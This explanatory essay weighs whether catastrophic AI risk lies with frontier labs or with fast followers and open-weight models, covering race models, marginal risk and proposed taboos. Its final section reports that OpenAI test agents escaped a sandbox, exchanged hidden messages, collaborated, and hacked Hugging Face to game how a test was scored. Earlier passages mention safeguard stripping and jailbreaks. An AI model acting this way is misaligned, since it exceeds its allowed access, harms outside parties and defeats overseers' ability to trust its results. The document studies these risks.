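# Whether catastrophic AI risk lies with the leading developers or with those who follow them

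## Two views of where the danger lies

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies train general-purpose models that can write software, help with scientific research and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Many researchers and officials, and several heads of the companies themselves, think such models could one day cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about which developers to worry about most. Some worry most about the few companies, mostly American, that build the most capable models. Others worry more about the developers that reach the same capabilities some months later, especially those that publish their models for anyone to download. Lawmakers cannot easily avoid the question, because a rule written for one group may barely affect the other.

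### Leaders, followers and open models

The *frontier* means the most capable AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. It also means the companies that build them, currently mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A *fast follower* is a developer that reaches a capability within about a year of the first developer to have it, and the delay between them is called the *lag*.

*Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help: training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring users, and closing accounts. During the lag, defenders may have some time, called the *preparation window*, to patch software or stockpile vaccines before a capability is available without safeguards.

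A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes them, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Outsiders can use a *closed model* only through its developer's own service. "Open source" is a common but looser label. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the term because many developers who publish weights do not release their training data and code.

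"Follower", "Chinese" and "open" are three different properties, though people often treat them as one. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has all three. Its weights are public, and CAISI, a US government testing centre, judged it about as capable overall as a model that OpenAI had released in December 2025. But Mistral, which also publishes weights, is French, and OpenAI, a leading American developer, published the weights of a model called gpt-oss in August 2025. A Chinese laboratory could also train a model for the army and keep it secret.

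In the US debate over open models in the summer of 2026, complaints about copying, China and openness were mixed together, though each applies to a different set of companies. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the performance of American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies for *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), the US trade representative called Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft, while advocates of open models feared that this approach would also restrict models built without copying. Although that headline presented OpenAI as an opponent of open models, by the following week the company had joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta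 and Google in signing a letter defending them, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported.

### The case against the frontier

Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 declared that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the second *International AI Safety Report*, written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, to risks of that sort.

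New AI capabilities appear first in the most capable system, when nobody has experience with anything like it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a related point about earlier models in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that the models of 2023 could not deceive or hack to any serious degree, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If that is right, the leader is the only developer that has to face each danger before anyone else has seen it.

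*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. ControlAI, a campaign group, describes it as more powerful than any individual, company or nation. *Loss of control* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, in ways they cannot stop. One superintelligence doing this would be enough to cause a catastrophe, so it would hardly matter how many other developers had a similar system or how carefully they guarded it.

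The last step concerns speed. In *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The leaders have the best systems for this work and the most computing power to run them on, so they could pull away from everyone else. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, calls this the biggest current problem that humans face from AI, and asks for a halt to frontier development. Present open-weight models, in this account, are not capable enough to start improving themselves, and the companies outside the frontier lack the computing power to use them for it. (danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models, and says so at the top.)

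People inside the leading companies share much of this view. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier companies, by the count Willison (2026) quotes, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that the industry might have to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

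Even someone who sees the leaders as the main danger may still need a rule for the followers, because if the present leaders stop, the next developer will in time become the frontier. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects that an international agreement will be necessary. ControlAI likewise wants to prevent anyone, anywhere, from building superintelligence.

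### The case against followers and open releases

Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI told reporters, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," as quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. His point is that a capability can spread without the safeguards around it. SaferAI had found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the leading American models on hacking and biology tasks, but far more likely to help with them.

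Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* how open-weight models can lose their safeguards. Many safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and someone who runs the model on their own machine can leave them out. Refusals are harder to remove because they are part of the model's trained behaviour, but a user can undo them by *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on a chosen set of examples. People have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. NIST, the US standards agency, found that GLM-5.2 resisted manipulative prompts better, if anything, than the other Chinese open-weight models it evaluated, but added that users who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which well-meaning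 users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to harmless work.

The developer also cannot watch what people do with the copies. A company with a closed model sees the requests that reach its service, can check who its customers are, and can cut off their access. Nobody can do this for all the users of a model that runs on thousands of private machines.

A developer cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss, an open-weight model, because people were downloading the larger version more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can take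 a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle to casual misuse, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere.

The risk from lesser models grows with the number of holders, unlike the risk from a single runaway superintelligence. If each holder of a dangerous model independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe among *n* holders is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand, the yearly chance is about 0.5 per cent for five holders and 63 per cent for a thousand. These numbers are only illustrative, and real holders differ enormously. To settle their disagreement, the two camps would have to estimate *p*, *n* and the chance that the first superintelligence escapes control. If that last chance were one in ten, the superintelligence's single owner would pose about as much danger as a hundred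 holders of the lesser model pose in a year.

Özcan and colleagues add that there is no common standard for release, so one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. The least cautious developer capable of building such a model then decides for everybody whether it is released. Özcan and colleagues propose tying openness to demonstrated safety. Papadatos says more bluntly that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

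Closed models are also vulnerable. The research group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many kinds of request, in closed models from xAI and Google. The companies can at least fix these flaws. A closed model whose weights were stolen would pose the same risks as an open one, and might be more capable. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025.

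### Marginal risk

The *marginal risk* of releasing a model is the danger the release adds, which is the probability of catastrophe if it goes ahead minus the probability if it does not. If an attacker could already get the same help from a textbook, a search engine or last month's open model, withholding the new model achieves little.

OpenAI did a version of this before it published gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might, and compared the result with open and closed models. The fine-tuned gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" threshold for biological risk.

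The answer can depend on the baseline chosen for comparison. A closed model that refuses to help with a weapon has not made that help available, so its capabilities should not count as part of the baseline. Bengio and colleagues also raise the problem that small increases in risk can accumulate. If ten successive releases each added 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of disaster, each would look acceptable compared with the one before, but together they would add two points.

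Supporters of open models rely heavily on the argument that the marginal risk of these models is small. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argued that even the best models then available gave bad actors only negligible advantages, and that restrictions would leave everyone renting essential technology from a handful of firms. Open models can also help people defend against attacks. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself against OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

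The commentary's claim about negligible advantages applied to August 2025 and is now dated. By October 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) was describing a wave of critical software vulnerabilities as the moment when the hacking risks of AI began to materialise.

Marginal risk also applies to leading developers. A follower that publishes something already in circulation adds little risk by this measure. But when a developer builds the first system of a new kind, all of its risk counts as added because there is no comparable system to measure it against.

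### Three catastrophes and two further positions

People disagree partly because they have different disasters in mind. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) sets out to map the risks of powerful AI, and Semafor picked out three of them: AI seizing power, autocratic states using AI for repression, and individuals making biological weapons.

The argument that the danger lies with leading developers is strongest for loss of control, where the most capable system matters most and a single failure may be irreversible. The argument that it lies with followers is strongest for *misuse*, when people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. An attacker does not need the best model, only one that is good enough for the attack and has no working safeguards. The division is not exact, since a careless follower could also lose control of a system, and a criminal could also trick a closed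 American model.

Domination by one state belongs to neither case. It supports a separate position, that the worst outcome is an authoritarian follower overtaking the leaders. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei ranked this above misuse and considered it irrelevant whether the overtaking model was open. He repeated the concern that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Amodei, 2026). People who hold this position agree that there is danger in leading the race, but they care a great deal about who leads. On this view, a slowdown that only the present leaders observe could make matters worse.

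The same November essay also contains a fourth position, that risk depends much more on how a developer behaves than on its place in the race. Amodei argues that whether a model can help build a weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs and tests, and that whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, takes a similar approach to terrorism by looking for specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that might contribute to an attack.

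Z.ai behaved differently across two releases, although it was a Chinese, open-weight follower both times. It published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company delayed publishing the next version's weights to allow for safety testing, because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Conduct is hard to use as a guide to risk, however, because outsiders can measure a model's capabilities far more easily than they can check a company's habits. Özcan and colleagues note that even when a developer has a written safety framework, outsiders cannot verify that the developer follows it.

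### What a taboo would forbid

Governments can respond with ordinary law, but some dangers have also produced a *taboo*, a shared rule that an act is unthinkable for a decent actor. Shame, condemnation and law all help enforce it. The best-known example is the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines this taboo as people's belief that using the weapons first is wrong, not merely the fact that nobody has used them since 1945. She also describes it as a "bright line", meaning that everyone would know at once if someone crossed it.

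The nuclear taboo covers the use of nuclear weapons, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 governs their possession. The treaty lets Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States keep their weapons pending disarmament and forbids its other members to acquire any. This is a *two-tier rule*, which forbids some actors from doing what it permits others to do. Anyone who wants a taboo for AI must similarly choose which act it should cover, and there are at least three options.

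A taboo on *building* a system beyond some level of capability would mainly constrain the current leaders, who will reach that level before their followers do. It addresses loss of control most directly, but it would not always be clear when a company had broken it, because each model is somewhat more capable than the last and a company can train one without telling anybody.

Releasing the weights of a dangerous model is much easier to condemn because it happens publicly and on a known date. A rule against it would mainly burden followers that publish their best models, such as Z.ai. Companies that sell access to closed models could carry on much as before, so in practice the rule would treat developers unequally even if its wording applied to everyone. It also would not cover a model that a state trained in secret for its own army.

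A taboo on *running a capable system without safeguards* would most closely resemble the nuclear taboo, since both concern use. It would apply to the widest group, including criminals who strip out a model's refusals, armies, hobbyists, and the leading companies when they switch safeguards off for their own research. The developer of a closed model can enforce such a rule on its customers. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can enforce it, and the taboo would have to restrain people running the model privately on their own machines.

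## How lead time and speed of progress decide which developers matter

A developer that trails the leader can change the outcome only if it arrives before the outcome is settled. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether a single AI project might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. If the leader's system goes from dangerous to dominant in less time than the followers' lag, their systems come too late to do good or harm.

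### From a head start to dominance

*Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading guide to part of Bostrom's book, lists the factors he thought would affect the gap between the first project and the second. Faster progress would widen it. The gap would also depend on how readily ideas spread, whether governments regulate or seize what the leader has built, and how easy it is for the leader to stay ahead. In some of Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead.

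A gap of that size can matter very little or a great deal, depending on the speed of progress. If capability doubles every year, a follower six months behind has about 70 per cent of the leader's capability. If it doubles every month, that follower has one sixty-fourth. Bostrom therefore thought that a second project could already be improving rapidly and still be far less capable when the first reached superintelligence.

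The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a guest passage in Grace's guide, arguing that new technologies usually spread worldwide because a small group does research more slowly than everyone else combined and normally earns more by selling an invention than by keeping it to itself. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a company with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold rise. Grace adds that even an AI more productive than all of humanity might give nobody a decisive advantage, because if its developer has sold copies to thousands of customers, those copies serve different aims and do not act together.

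The leader may be able to gain a decisive advantage without an abrupt jump in AI capability. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues from historical cases that a three-year lead could be decisive if progress ran ten times faster than usual, and a 0.3-year lead if it ran a hundred times faster. Either lead equals thirty years of progress at the usual pace. On those figures, a six-month lead would be decisive once progress was about sixty times faster, though Kokotajlo warns that this is an argument by analogy and at best one among many. RAND, an American research institute, describes an economic route to such an advantage, in which the leader deploys its AI, reinvests the proceeds in better AI and so widens its lead every year. Without that feedback, an early lead is only temporary.

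### Two comparisons with the lag

If an open-weight follower has a dangerous ability six months after a leader's system first has it, two other lengths of time matter, measured from the same starting day: how long the leader needs to become dominant, and how long defenders need to make the ability harmless, for instance by repairing the software it could be used to attack.

| Time needed | If the leader needs this long to become dominant | If defenders need this long to prepare |
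|---|---|---|
| 1 month | The follower arrives 5 months too late | Defences are ready 5 months early |
| 3 months | The follower arrives 3 months too late | Defences are ready 3 months early |
| 6 months | The follower arrives at the last moment | Defences are ready at the last moment |
| 12 months | The follower has 6 months to affect the outcome | People are exposed for 6 months |
| 3 years | The follower has 30 months to affect the outcome | People are exposed for 30 months |

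How long a follower's model endangers people depends on both how soon the leader's AI becomes dominant and how soon defences are ready. Suppose the follower is six months behind and defence takes three years. If dominance takes 12 months, the follower's model endangers people for six months. After that, the leader's AI can protect everyone or act unchecked, and the follower no longer matters much. If dominance takes a decade, the exposure lasts 30 months, until defences are ready.

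The comparisons also concern different kinds of capability. Dominance depends on how capable a developer's models are relative to its rivals', so a follower can be too far behind to have a realistic chance of it. That follower's model may still be able to do everything that frightened people about the leader's model six months earlier, and defence has to deal with what a model can do in absolute terms.

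Defenders can rarely use the whole lag between the leader and its followers to prepare. If the lag is six months and the leader spends two months testing its system before telling anyone about it, defenders have at most four months.

### How a close follower makes the leader less safe

A follower can do harm by making the leader hurry, as well as through its own AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses this with a simple mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

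A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters. When µ is small, a team can gain a great deal by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it is now ε more likely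 to cause a disaster. The gain and loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, and both *e* and µ equal to 1, the safety level and the chance of disaster are both one half.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the result depends on the gap Δ between the two most capable teams. The leader wins, but only if it keeps its safety low enough that the runner-up has no reason to overtake it. Say the gap is 0.3, enmity is 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up could win by dropping its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it about a 30 per cent chance of success, or it could let the leader win, which is worth 0.6 × (1 − 0.5), also 0.3. If the leader took any more care, the runner-up would do better by overtaking. The leader's equilibrium safety level is therefore Δ/*e*, where *e* is enmity. Here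 that is 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40 per cent.

If the runner-up catches up a little, so that the gap is 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80 per cent. Any disaster happens in the leader's system, because the runner-up has launched nothing. An investigator would therefore blame the leader, although the runner-up's progress is part of the cause. With a gap of 0.5 or more, the leader could have chosen complete safety without losing its lead.

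Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster. With µ at 1, the formulas in the paper give these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. But more teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With µ, the importance of skill, at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.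 This is because only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they don't know how close their rivals are, since a team that can't see a rival close behind has less reason to hurry. However, *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that a developer that overestimates its competitor may put too much into capability, and so take a bigger risk than it would if it knew the truth.

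### When the leader can wait

In this model each team chooses its safety level once, but real companies watch one another and can change course. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm is above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

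If the danger is small, both firms race. If it is large enough, the leader goes some distance past the threshold, then pauses until safety work catches up or its rival draws level. It may lose its lead by pausing, but a rival that catches up near the threshold has the same reason to stop. At intermediate levels of danger both patterns are stable, and which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

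When the two firms are level and exactly at the threshold, suppose for illustration that their profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if both raced, and that safety advances at half of racing speed. If both slow to the pace of safety, they give up 10 points of growth a year. Joint restraint then pays them more than a joint race if racing carries a steady risk of disaster above about 10 per cent a year. The risk has to be that high partly because these firms care only about their own profits and not about what a disaster does to everyone else.

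Secrecy weakens restraint in this game because a firm that can hide its progress until deployment can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and so gains more by cheating. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a related problem, in which firms want to stop only if their rivals do, and imperfect monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information therefore does not apply to an agreed slowdown, in which each side needs to see whether the other has kept its word.

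Other theorists get far more pessimistic or optimistic results by changing the payoffs. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe is, because the loss falls on all of them and cancels out when each compares its options. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium. Its model treats racing as 85 per cent safe. If a country loses only a tenth of the prize by coming second, even one certain to come second gets 0.9 from a joint moratorium, more than the 0.85 it could get by racing and winning. The calculation would differ for a country that expects a rival's victory to be ruinous, an expectation close to what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity.

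Evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up volunteers and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved them one step forward. Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more, but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so. Those who were behind also chose it more than those who were ahead.

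That is weak evidence that a reckless follower makes the leader more reckless. The researchers had planned to test whether higher risk made people more careful, and found no difference between maximum setback risks of 60 and 90 per cent. They looked at race position afterwards, and its effect was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would hurt the loser too.

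### Counting developers

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Under the argument from numbers, the other developers can cause one too, so the earlier formula for holders of a dangerous model, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also applies to them. In an invented example, one leader has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and twenty followers have a 0.5 per cent chance each. Each follower is a tenth as likely as the leader to cause a catastrophe, but the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. Eleven followers would be enough to exceed the leader's 5 per cent.

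This depends heavily on the failures being independent. Twenty companies that run the same open-weight model share its flaws. If a flaw causes a catastrophe at all of them or at none, the chance of at least one catastrophe is only 0.5 per cent. If half of each follower's risk comes from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the chance is about 5.1 per cent, roughly the same as the leader's. But when a shared flaw does cause harm, it does so in twenty places at once. Misuse is closer to the independent case, since separate criminals make separate decisions even when they use the same model.

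The leader's *p* may also rise as its systems become more capable. If it rises from 5 to 10 per cent, the leader is again more dangerous than the twenty followers combined. But the followers will eventually reach the leader's earlier level of capability. If each of them then also has the 5 per cent risk that the leader had at that level, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the twenty causes a catastrophe. Better defences could lower that chance, so it matters a great deal how much time defenders need.

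Even developers who mean well can add to the risk. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who could each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each honestly but imperfectly judges whether the step would do good, and takes it if they think it would, so the most optimistic person decides for all of them. In the late 1970s, for instance, only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought secrecy was doing more harm than publication would.

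The calculation is the same as in the argument from numbers, except that *p* is now the chance of misjudging the step. Suppose the step's true value is −1, and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person working alone wrongly goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50 per cent with four people and 97 per cent with twenty. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position hold back more than their own judgement suggests, and increasingly so as the number of people who could act grows. In one version of their model, the estimated benefit each person should require before acting rises from 0.54 with two people to 1 with four.

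People usually cite the unilateralist's curse as an argument against open releases, but it also applies to building superintelligence. If five companies could build one and four decide that it is too dangerous, the fifth can still go ahead. The reverse problem arises when something needs everyone's agreement, because one mistaken party can spoil it, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. A pause among AI developers would be vulnerable in this way.

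Two things limit the argument. Developers who read the same test results will tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors are not independent. Caution also has drawbacks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour their principle.

### Whether a six-month lead is protection enough

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) thinks that the danger of an open-weight AI taking over is limited. He says the best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open model for several years and seem likely to stay there. If the leaders' AI is *aligned* (pursues the aims people intended), it will have six months to warn everyone about the unaligned open models that are coming and to help prepare for them. Alexander expects defence to have the advantage even after that. He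 worries more about people misusing open models, but argues separately for waiting until the first serious warning.

*Some thoughts on open-source AI* reaches a similar view with a different argument. It argues that rogue open models that spread across the internet would not gain much power, and that AIs working inside influential institutions are a bigger worry. It favors keeping open models a year or two behind the frontier so that the world can prepare.

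Alexander's argument depends on the leaders' AI being aligned, and he says nobody yet knows how to align AI. Willison recounts that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face the month before. But if the leaders cannot control their systems, those systems pose a takeover danger before open models do, so this gap in his argument does not restore the case against open models.

The difficult case is in between, where a leader could align its system if it took the time. If alignment takes four months and the follower is six months behind and does no alignment work, the aligned AI has two months to help with defence before an unaligned equivalent is available to everyone. If alignment takes eight months, the unaligned equivalent is available first. Alexander's six months have to cover both alignment and defence, and Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that a close follower would also tempt the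 leader to skimp on alignment.

The lag may also change. Uren wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that open-weight models had closed the gap in hacking ability. Cheaper training could narrow it in other fields too, but the gap could instead grow if leaders use their own AI to speed up research. In case open models do catch up, *Some thoughts on open-source AI* suggests a compulsory delay before a developer publishes a new model's weights, so that defenders can use the model first.

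Whether defence has the advantage surely varies from one threat to another. A company can repair a known software flaw in days if it is paying attention. But where attacks are easy and protection is slow to build, six months of warning may achieve very little, even with excellent advice from AI.

### The objection that scenarios leave out open models

*AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes the next few years almost entirely through one leading American company and its Chinese rival. A critical post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, objects that the scenario mentions open source only once, in passing. In the scenario, an American system of February 2028 can supply plans for *mirror life*, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that could destroy the biosphere. With open models about a year behind the frontier, the post argues,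 anyone could have the same plans by February 2029. The post also argues that an AI that would be terrifying out of human control in 2027 would not be harmless in 2028, when anybody could run one without precautions.

Kokotajlo replies in the comments that the world would have changed by then. Many superintelligences would be working for the leading powers, with access to intelligence agencies' data, and would probably discover any terrorist group building a weapon. If an attack happened anyway, they would know how to contain it or limit the damage. "One year is already a long time in AI," he writes, but during an intelligence explosion it "means irrelevance". He also doubts that any minor laboratory would release such a model, given the obvious risks, and says more than once that he is not confident.

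The objector asked for research to support this, and Kokotajlo pointed to his own team's forecasts of how fast AI would improve. He had no survey of researchers and said he would not trust one, because hardly anyone has thought seriously about the topic. The disagreement is therefore mostly about speed. If superintelligence arrives within months of the first dangerous systems, as in *AI 2027*, the scenario can reasonably leave out the followers. If it takes several years, the scenario omits a long period in which many people have dangerous models and there is no superintelligence to stop them.

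In Kokotajlo's reply, open models stop mattering because somebody has become powerful enough to suppress them. His superintelligences protect the world by watching everyone closely, and he says that in the scenario's darker ending they would realistically strike first at rivals that posed a real threat. This protection works only if the superintelligences are aligned, and it offers little comfort to readers who fear concentrated power as much as terrorism.

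The objection is strongest when the leader slows down. In one branch of *AI 2027*, the leading company slows down to make its AI safe, and the objector argues that this gives people more time to misuse open models before a superintelligence can police them. Suppose the leader needs five months to go from a dangerous system to dominance, and an open-weight follower is six months behind. The follower would then reach a dangerous system one month after the leader became dominant. If the leader pauses for three months and the follower does not, the leader needs eight months, and the follower reaches a dangerous system two months before the leader is dominant.

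## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

One premise of the argument against the leading developers is that a company can lose control of its own AI before anyone outside has used it. In July 2026 this happened to OpenAI, on a limited scale. While the company was testing how well its models could hack, copies of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack it.

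### From a failed test to a real attack

The test, called ExploitGym, gives a model software with a known flaw, which the model must use to retrieve a hidden string of characters. Retrieving the string proves that the attack worked. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each a separate copy of a model with its own task, and meant them to work alone and without internet access.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of its models. Some agents kept trying, found a way to leave one another messages, and began to cooperate. About 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

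In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents in contact with one another and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of those involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The agents had worked out the answers to their tasks within hours. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so they could make it look as though they had found the answers honestly. They had misunderstood the scoring, and OpenAI's version of the test would have accepted their answers anyway.

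| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to the test and decide that it can continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal system, repairs it and restarts the tests |
| 8 July | Agents get back online and start exchanging messages again |
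| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads the company to suspect its agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

OpenAI investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research group that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who spent six days at its offices. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. Their brief did not cover the company's safeguards, its response or how the behaviour arose in training. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI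 agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) noted that OpenAI has confirmed the figure of 700 agents. Most of what outsiders know about why the safeguards failed comes from OpenAI.

On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the main model. It also paused some training of models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It now requires automatic monitoring of a model's written reasoning during tests like this one. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

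### Harm without a release, a theft or a criminal

Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the main model, and nobody outside the company had it. Nobody had stolen it or asked it to attack anyone. Neither a ban on publishing dangerous weights nor checks on customers would have prevented the attack.

Outsiders could not have known that the model existed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) suggested that the attacker was using either a jailbroken model from a commercial service or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both guesses were about misuse. Hugging Face knows the AI industry unusually well, but the disclosure did not mention the possibility that a leading company's unreleased model had carried out the attack by itself.

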